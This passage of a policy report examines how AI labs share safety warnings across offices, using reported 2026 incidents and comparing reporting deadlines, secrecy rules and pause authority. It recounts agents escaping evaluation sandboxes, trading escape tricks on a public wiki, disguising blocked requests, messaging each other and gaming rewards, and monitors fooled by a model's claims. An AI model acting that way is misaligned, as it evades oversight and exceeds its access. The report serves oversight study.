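Much of the public discussion has been about monitoring instead. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, argues that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI has since replayed the agents' activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes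 later.

These are large improvements, and OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But the replay shows only that an alert would have arrived in time. An alert did arrive on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and staff let the run continue. Faster detection would have helped only if staff had responded differently to the alert. This is presumably why OpenAI now also expects staff who receive alerts to pause activity they cannot quickly clear.

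There may have been another unheeded warning at OpenAI. Two employees emailed senior executives to say that staff were not monitoring models closely enough during safety tests, according to a New York Times report summarised in Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*. The executives told staff to finish the tests as fast as possible so that models could be released on time, and the two employees said that no extra safeguards followed. Their complaint was less specific than a sighting of a message board, but it was still a safety finding because it cast doubt on the company's ability to notice the next problem. The email reached people with the authority to respond, so neither distance nor a missing channel explains much here. If the account is right, the executives gave speed more weight than the warning.

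### Bing's chatbot and a complaint from India

An earlier case involved Microsoft and its partner OpenAI. On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. According to the complaint, the chatbot had insulted the user and said that reporting it would be useless because nobody would listen. Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for a chatbot it was testing in its search engine, Bing.

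Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023, 76 days after the complaint. Within about a week, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot threatened or insulted them, or said it loved them. Microsoft said chats of 15 or more questions could lead the chatbot to give unhelpful answers or adopt a tone the company had not intended. The company then limited each conversation to five exchanges. The November complaint attracted wide attention only after the launch.

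Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature that was based on earlier models and that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. It said that lessons from those tests had helped shape the new Bing. This explains why someone in India had used the chatbot before the launch, but it doesn't show whether anyone responsible for the launch had read the complaint.

It is still unknown what happened to the complaint inside Microsoft. The user posted it on a public forum, where volunteers often answer questions and product teams may see only a fraction of the posts. Perhaps no Microsoft employee read it, or a support worker read it and treated it as coming from one angry customer. An engineer may even have passed it on to colleagues who decided that it concerned an old model. The user had noticed the problem and reported it, but inside Microsoft her warning may have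 gone unnoticed, not been shared, or been dismissed.

A separate dispute concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review powerful models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. By his account, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

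Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The company said the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but approved them afterwards. Microsoft's correction supports the central part of Kokotajlo's account, but it does not prove that the November complaint came from one of those tests, because the user may have been talking to an older model.

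News of the unapproved test also spread poorly within OpenAI. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that nobody had told OpenAI's board of directors, a separate body, about it. The board's independent members found out by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the test. If they had met by video that day, they might never have found out.

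The time difference between the tests in India and Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond cannot explain the 11 weeks in the Sydney case, because Redmond is only 13 and a half hours behind in winter. Bird and colleagues also found little visible harm from distance in Windows Vista, which Microsoft wrote partly in India.

Boundaries between a support forum and a product team, between a small trial and a global launch, and between two companies that had to approve the same model explain the failure better than bad judgement does. Confidence in this explanation should be low for the complaint itself, since one email showing that a launch manager had read it would point to bad judgement instead. The evidence about the safety board is stronger, because Microsoft has conceded that the board's review did not come first. The board depends on the companies to bring it their tests, so it could not review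 one it didn't know about. If Kokotajlo is right about what the board did once it knew, its own judgement also failed.

### Anthropic: warnings in records nobody had checked

In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, as in OpenAI's, the lab's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. But Anthropic has reported no equivalent of the late-May sighting or the June alert. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nobody at Anthropic or Irregular, the outside firm that built the evaluations, knew until July that the test machines had internet access.

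The cause was a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic has not explained exactly what each side believed, but the two companies did not both know that the environment was online. One side could have tried to connect to the internet from the test machines and sent the other the result.

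Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Records of that incident had existed for about three months, but staff found them within a day once they looked for the right thing. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

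Reading more records at random would probably not have helped. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen records would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Reviewers needed to know what to look for, and they learned that from OpenAI's disclosure. Warnings from another lab can therefore be valuable even when its models and software are different.

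Anthropic's first search also missed a set of records, which the company found in August while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million (about 1.9%) that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

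The wider search is reassuring, but it depends on a model recognising problems in another model's records. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event, and the monitors missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. A human reviewer in a hurry could make the same mistake.

Anthropic has also changed its interpretation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It now says that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. Staff who read only the July account could have concluded that a closed network would solve the whole problem. They need the correction as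 much as the original finding, particularly if they decide how to train the next model.

On present evidence, nobody noticed these warnings, and the best explanation is the boundary between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Judgement played a smaller part. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have checked the records more thoroughly, but neither is known to have seen a sign of trouble and dismissed it. Nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that distance between its own offices contributed.

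The classification may change. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter of September 2 whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before July 23, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. He wrote that he had asked in August about earlier sightings and that Anthropic's response had not addressed the question. If someone at Irregular saw unexpected traffic in April and mentioned it only to a colleague, the warning was unshared, and a better scan of the records would matter less than a named person at Anthropic whom Irregular's engineers could call.

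## Deadlines that force sharing and rules that restrict it

Clock start, the moment from which a regulator counts a reporting deadline, affects how quickly staff need to share findings with one another. If the clock starts when any employee learns of a problem, every day a warning sits in the wrong inbox leaves the company less time to report it. If it starts when senior staff decide that a reportable incident has occurred, a warning can move between offices for weeks before the deadline starts to run.

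Other rules slow the sharing of findings. Export controls, privacy law and a lab's own secrecy rules can prevent an engineer in London from showing evidence to a colleague in Singapore, even if that colleague is best able to explain it.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it, according to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the 15 days as running from the incident itself. On that reading, a developer that discovered a June incident in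 August would already have missed the deadline.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that such an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

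The second trigger matters because a company could otherwise postpone its deadline by not deciding whether an incident has occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, her memo on the planned amendments mentioned only a determination, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text joins the two triggers with "or", and presumably whichever comes first counts, since the second would otherwise make no difference. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* supports this reading by describing a duty to report whenever developers reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

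The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta declined to in 2025. The deadlines in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* run from when signatories "become aware" of their model's involvement in a serious incident. It is enough for them to suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

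| | Clock start | Deadline | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that there was a critical safety incident, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
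| EU code | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; in use since August 2025 |

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the two-day and 15-day deadlines to Article 55 of the Act, but they come from the code. A company that hasn't signed the code must still report serious incidents, but it doesn't have a fixed number of days to do so.

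The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the root cause by then. The current rules largely avoid this problem. Under the EU code, the first report can omit the root cause, and the company adds information at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. California and New York ask for a short, plain description and let developers amend it later. A lab can therefore meet these deadlines before its engineers agree on what happened, provided that someone has told the people who file the reports that there was an incident.

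### Whose knowledge counts

None of the three texts specifies who at the company has to discover the incident, hold the belief or become aware. For a lab with several sites, this can matter more than the length of the deadline. Suppose an engineer in Tokyo learns enough on day 0 to believe that a critical incident has occurred. The safety team in San Francisco hears about it on day 6, and executives decide on day 20 that it meets the legal definition.

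| Rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| 72 hours after any employee has grounds for belief | Day 3 |
| 72 hours after the safety team has grounds for belief | Day 9 |
| 15 days after any employee discovers the incident | Day 15 |
| 15 days after the safety team discovers it | Day 21 |
| 72 hours after executives reach a decision | Day 23 |

A 72-hour deadline that starts late can thus produce a later report than a 15-day deadline that starts early.

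Time differences between offices can use up most of a short deadline that starts early. In the earlier example of two offices open from nine to five, a finding sent from San Francisco on a Friday waits an average of 60 hours for London to open. If the 72 hours started when the finding was sent, London has 12 left on average. If London needs to ask San Francisco a question to understand the finding, the answer takes 24 hours and arrives after the deadline. The lab would need somebody on call at the weekend to avoid this delay.

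Courts in other fields have had to decide what a company knows. In 1995 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, ruled on Meridian, a Hong Kong investment company. Two of its managers had bought a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling Meridian's board. New Zealand law required large shareholders to identify themselves as soon as they knew of their holding, and Meridian argued that it hadn't known. The judges held that the company knew what the manager who bought the shares knew, because otherwise a board could escape the duty by paying little attention to its staff.

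An American appeals court had gone further in 1987, in a case about the Bank of New England's failure to report large cash withdrawals. It approved the trial judge's instruction to the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, even if no single employee knew everything, observing that "corporations compartmentalize knowledge". But in 2010 another appeals court refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

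If a court applied the 1987 approach to a lab, the deadline could start running when three teams held one clue each, before anyone had put the clues together. The Meridian approach is less demanding. It would probably cover an incident responder who recognises an attack, because recognising attacks is her job, but perhaps not a cost engineer who sees a short log and thinks it is a billing oddity. Courts seem unlikely to accept that a lab knows nothing until its chief executive does. It is unclear which standard between these extremes a court would apply.

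According to OpenAI, a team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the board. The sighting may not have been reportable under any of these rules. If it had been, the company's deadline would have depended on whether the team's knowledge counted as the company's.

### The answer from drug safety

Under the European Medicines Agency's guidance on monitoring side effects, a drug company's reporting period starts as soon as a valid report reaches any of its personnel, including sales representatives and contractors. Counting that date as day zero, the company has 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction to regulators and 90 days to report a non-serious one.

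A report is valid once it contains an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Nobody has to show that the medicine caused the reaction. If a doctor in Milan mentions a patient's seizure to a sales representative, the company's 15 days run even if the representative doesn't pass the report on. Companies therefore have a strong reason to train staff who work far from the safety department and to make reports easy to forward. Many require staff to forward them within one working day.

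This rule is harder for labs to copy because AI incidents are harder to recognise. A sales representative can identify a patient and a drug without understanding pharmacology, whereas someone who notices agents exchanging messages may need an expert to explain why it matters. European regulators also have databases and statisticians to look for patterns in the more than one million reports of suspected side effects they receive each year. A lab that forwarded every oddity to a regulator would overload it, just as the lab's own reviewers are already overloaded.

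The rule would work better as a lab's internal policy than as a law. A lab could start its clock when any employee, at any site, can name the model version, what the model did, who or what it affected and who saw it. The safety team would then have a fixed time, perhaps one working day, to decide whether the finding might be reportable. The lab would meet the legal deadline however a court interpreted "discovering", and an employee in Tokyo would not have to know California law before telling the safety team.

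### A German wiki and an Australian portal

Two incidents in 2026 show how much time can pass between someone learning of a problem and a report of it. The first involved a German wiki for software developers that had been almost dormant for ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts there by AI agents. OpenAI had given the agents timed web-search tasks, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways to escape their closed environment.

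The agents first managed to write to the wiki on May 24. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting their pages. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the site the way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode on September 5, 76 days after those visits began and only after Reuters had reported it.

The visits strongly suggest that someone at OpenAI knew in June, although a network address can't show who that person was or whom they told. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

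OpenAI explains that it treated the wiki as a research matter. It had historically discussed misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intended, in research publications and in the documents that accompany new models, but it handled the July break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it quickly. The label can also determine which colleagues hear about a finding. A security incident brings in responders and lawyers within hours, while a research finding may wait for the next publication. An engineer at another site who needed to know that agents could communicate through public websites would have been better off if OpenAI had treated the wiki as a security incident.

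The incident fits the EU code poorly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, and a dormant wiki full of agents' posts is neither. The code calls for data on near misses in reports of related serious incidents, but sets no deadline for reporting a near miss alone. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the company reported it in June or after the press did.

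Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that the American transparency laws would not cover such events. He is probably right, though the case is less clear than he suggests. Most of the critical safety incidents the RAISE Act defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke this. Some of the agents shared a trick for disguising blocked requests as traffic to a legitimate address, which looks like such a technique. But the law also requires the behaviour to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that cheating on search tasks does not.

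The second incident involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's models entered it in June 2026, OpenAI knew by August, and the company reported it to the Australian government on September 10. The report came 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of the entry, depending on the day in August. It would have missed the EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach regardless of the day, and would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the entry on August 26 or later.

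These comparisons show how the deadlines would have worked, but they do not establish that OpenAI broke a law. None of the three sets of rules was written to inform the Australian government. Even a perfect reporting law would not have shortened the delay between June and August, because a deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up discovery. Staff at OpenAI's Sydney office could have helped to reach the right officials quickly, but only if someone had told them.

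### OpenAI's procedure of September 2026

On September 16, OpenAI responded to the criticism by publishing a procedure for disclosing misalignment in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with accounts of six incidents. Any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). Investigators consider what happened, what remains unknown and whether the case affected anyone outside the company.

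Each case then goes on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including many that involve other organisations, go on a slower track with no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Security, legal duties and agreements with affected parties can delay the details, though the company may publish an initial notice first. Employees who think a case should be disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them.

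Twelve business days, which is less than three weeks, is a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. The company admitted that its disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* show the resulting delays. OpenAI discovered several of the six incidents on May 25, 114 days before it published them, and the most recent on August 9, 38 days before publication.

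The procedure was designed to inform the public, but it could also help staff at other sites, since an engineer in London can read the company's website even if nobody in San Francisco thinks to write to her. But six business days is too long to wait for an internal warning about a dangerous fault. The cases that matter most will also probably be on the slow track, since a break-in at another company is almost certain to be complex. And an employee "may" flag a case, so the London cost engineer is not required to do so.

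OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separately covers employees' wider concerns about safety. It applies to all staff and includes an appendix with terms for particular countries. AIWI, an organisation that works on AI whistleblowing, reports that OpenAI promises to acknowledge a concern within two business days and send an update within 30 days. If the company keeps this promise, it would address the fear that warnings have no effect, which matters especially to an employee who cannot ask in person. The policy also promises to involve only people with a "legitimate need to know". This protects the employee who raises the concern, but a colleague with further evidence may never hear about it.

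### What a colleague abroad may not see

Compartmentalisation means limiting information to those who need it for their work. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had used "information tenting" while developing its o1 model. Staff had to check that a colleague was also inside the project's "tent" before discussing the project in shared offices. An evaluator in London who is outside such a tent may not know that a model exists, so she could find a flaw in the test its developers rely on without knowing that her finding is urgent.

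Companies choose how much to restrict internal sharing, but the law also imposes some restrictions. Under American export rules, sending controlled technology or source code to another country is an export and may need a licence. Showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has protected status. The rules could therefore restrict sharing between colleagues in the same American office as well as between offices in different countries.

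Most safety findings are unlikely to contain controlled technology. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, which would have involved labs much more in the export control system. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. General controls on certain chip designs, software and biological technology remain. An engineer who can't tell whether her log contains anything controlled may still decide it is safer not to send it, so a lab needs someone who can quickly tell her.

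Findings from testing AI models for nuclear risks face the strictest limits on sharing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, and access generally requires American citizenship and a security clearance. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. A British safety researcher in London normally can't see the classified questions or the government's assessment of the answers, and sometimes even a test's result may be classified. She could therefore be responsible for a filter without knowing which of its failures worried the government.

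Much dangerous biological detail was never classified. A lab that tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen produces transcripts that might also help someone do so. Export rules cover technology for producing certain listed pathogens, but otherwise the lab largely decides who reads the transcripts. If it limits them to a few biologists in San Francisco, a tester in Tokyo can't check whether the model gives the same answer in Japanese.

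An American advisory board proposed a similar restriction in 2011, after two laboratories had made bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air. It recommended publishing the results but giving the methods only to people with a legitimate need. Nobody could quickly agree on how to choose those people or send them the methods across borders. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the authors had revised their papers, and both papers appeared in full. The Dutch government also required the scientist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to the American journal that was to publish it.

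European privacy law affects findings that include users' conversations. An employee in San Francisco who opens a Dublin user's chat log on a European server may be transferring personal data outside the EU. Such transfers are legal to countries whose data protection the EU has approved, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, and to American companies that have signed up to a framework in force since 2023. To share data with colleagues in Singapore, India or Australia, a lab usually relies on standard contracts and extra checks. Privacy law also requires a company to use no more personal data than it needs, so an employee in Dublin may have to remove names from a log before sending it, which can hide the fact that several suspicious accounts belong to one person.

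Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. In the United States, it can cover what employees at any level tell the company's lawyers in order to get legal advice. English courts define the client more narrowly, as the people authorised to seek and receive the advice. In EU competition investigations, communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged. A memo that is protected in San Francisco may lose its protection in London or Brussels, so lawyers have reason not to share it with offices there.

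Privilege protects communications, but the underlying facts remain open to discovery. An engineer can still tell the Tokyo site that the monitor stops after four hours. In practice, lawyers' caution can also keep people from sharing the facts. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed and surveyed people who respond to computer break-ins. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write down their recommendations or even produce a report, and limited who inside the company could see the findings. A written report creates a risk in court, but without one, engineers at another site may repeat the mistake it would have described.

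### Leaks against missed dangers

The first reason to restrict sharing is the risk of theft. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI systems. The New York Times reported the same year that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions. An open forum for safety concerns is useful to staff at every site and would also be useful to an intruder, because it could list the weaknesses of every safeguard in the company.

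Another, more unusual reason for secrecy is that a lab's own agents may read the reports. In one of OpenAI's six September incidents, models left messages for one another in an internal software repository. If engineers describe a monitor's flaw somewhere agents can search, the agents might read about it before anyone fixes it.

The case for wide access is that nobody can be sure in advance who needs a piece of information. The cost engineer in London had no obvious need to know about the release, but she was the one who saw the short log. To compare what a lab gains and risks with each reader, suppose a randomly chosen employee has a 1% chance of recognising what a finding means and a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, while a specialist has a 10% chance of recognising what it means and is no more likely to leak it.

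| Who can read the finding | Chance that somebody recognises the danger | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 employees chosen at random | 39% | 5% |
| 300 employees chosen at random | 95% | 26% |
| 2,000 employees chosen at random | almost 100% | 86% |
| 30 specialists | 96% | 3% |

Thirty specialists do as well as 300 other employees, with about a ninth of the risk. This favours restriction if the lab can identify the right specialists. If it has misunderstood the danger, it may pick 30 people with the wrong expertise and believe it has been careful and open. A finding about a single dangerous recipe may justify the smallest possible group. A leak about a broken monitor usually stops being harmful once the monitor is repaired, so the lab can share that finding with many more people.

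### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War tested both arguments. The army divided the work between secret sites about 2,000 kilometres apart. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the uranium, and scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, described the consequences in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* (1975).

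The physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge from Los Alamos and saw workers moving a container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to. The army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and had concluded that the plant would never have enough in one place to be dangerous. They did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that drive the chain reaction. In solution, far less uranium can start a reaction and release deadly radiation.

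Segrè checked where uranium would accumulate in the plant, while groups at Los Alamos calculated the safe quantities. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. He expected the army to object to telling the plant's engineers how the reaction worked. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had told him to answer any objection by saying that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers were fully informed. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. The engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

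Secrecy caused a problem here that the officers could not have corrected by themselves. They had considered the danger and had a reason for dismissing it, but the fact they were missing was at another site, and they couldn't ask for it because they didn't know it existed. Sharing information only with people who need it works only if somebody knows both the information and the need, and before Segrè's visit nobody did. His visit was also meant to check how Oak Ridge was measuring its uranium, so the discovery was partly luck.

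Oak Ridge is also an example of why labs might restrict sharing. George Koval, a Soviet spy in the American army, worked there as a health physics officer. His job monitoring radiation gave him access to much of the site, and so a broad view that compartmentalisation denied to nearly everyone else. Russia did not reveal his spying until 2007. People who collect safety findings from every site of an AI lab similarly need unusually careful vetting, since they may know more about the lab's weaknesses than most executives.

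The story is limited as evidence because Feynman told it three decades later, as an entertaining recollection in which he is the hero. Oak Ridge had no such accident during the war, so nobody can say how close it came to one. In 1958, when the danger was well known, uranium solution leaked into a drum at the same site and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation. Knowing the danger had allowed people to design safeguards, but someone still had to notice that the solution was in the wrong container.

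### Sending the warning without the secret

A lab can often tell another site how serious a finding is and what to do about it without revealing the sensitive details. Intelligence agencies have a standard method for this, called a tearline. The full report appears above a line, and a version that a wider group can read appears below it. For a safety finding, the shorter version would give the severity level, the affected model, the required action, the deadline and the name of someone allowed to see the full report.

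| What the lab withholds | What it could still send |
|---|---|
| The design of an unreleased model | Don't use this version for unattended tasks until Thursday |
| A transcript with biological instructions | The filter misses one class of requests; send all flagged Japanese chats to the biology team |
| A user's identity | These six accounts appear to belong to one person |
| A lawyer's advice | The monitor stops after four hours in the version released on Monday |

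Anthropic's nuclear work included a compromise between sharing and secrecy. In August 2025 the company said the National Nuclear Security Administration had given it a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's engineers use it. They built a classifier that caught about 95% of the dangerous queries in a preliminary test on artificial conversations, with no false alarms. The engineers could use the government's knowledge without receiving the secrets behind it, but they had less basis for judging whether the list was complete.

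The recipients of a short warning have to trust its sender, and they will trust head office less if it often demands urgent action without giving a reason. Where the law allows, it would help to have a named person at each site who may read the full evidence. That person can confirm that the instruction makes sense locally and answer some questions without waiting for the San Francisco office to open.

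Feynman raised a more serious objection at Oak Ridge. He thought the engineers could not follow safety rules unless they understood how the danger arose. Suppose a monitor stops watching an agent after four hours, but the San Francisco office tells the Tokyo office only that no agent may run unattended for more than four hours. An engineer in Tokyo might split a nine-hour task into three three-hour runs that start automatically one after another. She would have followed the rule exactly, but if the monitor counts the three runs as one session, the last five hours will go unwatched. Telling her that the monitor stops watching would have shown her what to check without revealing anything about the model's design.

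## Authority to pause, restart and overrule

The right colleague may receive and understand a warning but not be allowed to act on it. Decision rights are the rules on who may pause, stop, restart or release something. In the case of the short monitor log, they determine whether the London engineer can halt the nine-hour tasks herself or needs permission from San Francisco, and who may restart them.

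### Advice, veto and the power to stop

"Having a say" can mean several things. An adviser can give an opinion, which the decision-maker can ignore. Someone with a veto can block a release by refusing the consent it requires. Someone with the power to stop can halt work already under way without asking anybody. An evaluator in London with a veto over releases could block next month's launch, but she couldn't stop a training run in progress, because continuing it doesn't require her consent.

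For a lab with several sites, the most important difference is what happens while the person with the right is asleep.

| Right | What the person can do | What happens if she is asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend a decision | The decision-maker can go ahead without her |
| Veto | Refuse consent that a release needs | The release waits |
| Power to stop | Halt work that is under way | The work continues |
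| Power to restart | Let halted work resume | The work stays halted |
| Power to overrule | Replace someone else's decision | The decision stands |

A lab that gives its London safety lead the power to stop a run in San Francisco also needs a way to wake her at night, or a deputy in another time zone, because the run continues until someone stops it. A veto or the power to restart a run protects the lab even while she is asleep, because the work waits for her approval.

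Labs can often pause a training run with little disruption, because they regularly save copies of the model and can resume from the last one. The main loss is the time the computers sit idle. Labs can also return to an earlier copy. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards, and resumed from a copy made before it had learned to do so. Pausing a service that customers depend on is more disruptive, because a hospital or a bank may be using it. A lab could reasonably let many people pause a test but far fewer switch off a product.

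### Three ways to divide authority

In a central design, one safety team decides for every site. If that team is in San Francisco and nobody is on call, a request from London has to wait for the office to open. The team applies one standard everywhere, and managers in London can't pressure it in person. But it is close to the executives who want the release, and it knows less than a local team would about what staff in Tokyo have seen.

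In a local design, each site has a safety lead who can pause and restart work there. She can act within minutes during her working day and can look at the evidence with the person who found it. But a model's training and use can be spread across several sites. A team in San Francisco may start a training run on computers in Texas while engineers in London and Tokyo use an earlier version of the same model. If the London lead pauses that version there because its monitor is broken and the Tokyo lead disagrees, the agents in Tokyo keep running with the same broken monitor. A local lead may also find it hard to stop the work of colleagues she sees every day.

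In a mixed design, any site may pause work, but only one named central role may restart it. This lowers the chance of a wrong restart. Suppose a lab has six sites, and each safety lead has an independent 5% chance of misjudging the danger in a given case. If any of the six can pause a safe run, the chance of a needless pause is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The chance of a wrong restart is the same if any of the six can restart a dangerous run, but falls to 5% if only a central role with the same error rate can do so.

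Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value is likely to take it. The mixed design leads to more needless pauses, which usually waste some computing time, but fewer unsafe restarts. The 26% is probably too high, because leads who look at the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. As their judgements become more alike, the advantage of the mixed design shrinks, but so does the number of needless pauses.

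| | Central function | Site leads | Any site pauses, one role restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a pause | Minutes with paging, hours without | Minutes while the site is at work | Minutes while any informed site is at work |
| Speed of a restart | Depends on one team | Fast | Depends on one person or a deputy |
| Consistency | High | Low | High for restarts, lower for pauses |
| Independence | From local managers, but less from executives | From head office, but less from local colleagues | A site can act against head office's wishes until the restart |
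| Main cost | A central rota | A qualified lead and deputy at every site | A central rota and needless pauses |

Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. If six sites each have a lead and a deputy, the lab needs 12 people with enough expertise to decide on a restart. The mixed design still needs the five central employees, but its site leads can have other jobs, because recognising a reason to pause takes less expertise than showing that it is safe to continue.

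Under the mixed design, a site can pause a run but only the central role can lift the pause, so somebody senior has to find out why the site imposed it. If a local lead could also restart the run, they might solve the problem without head office hearing of it.

### Who decides at the labs

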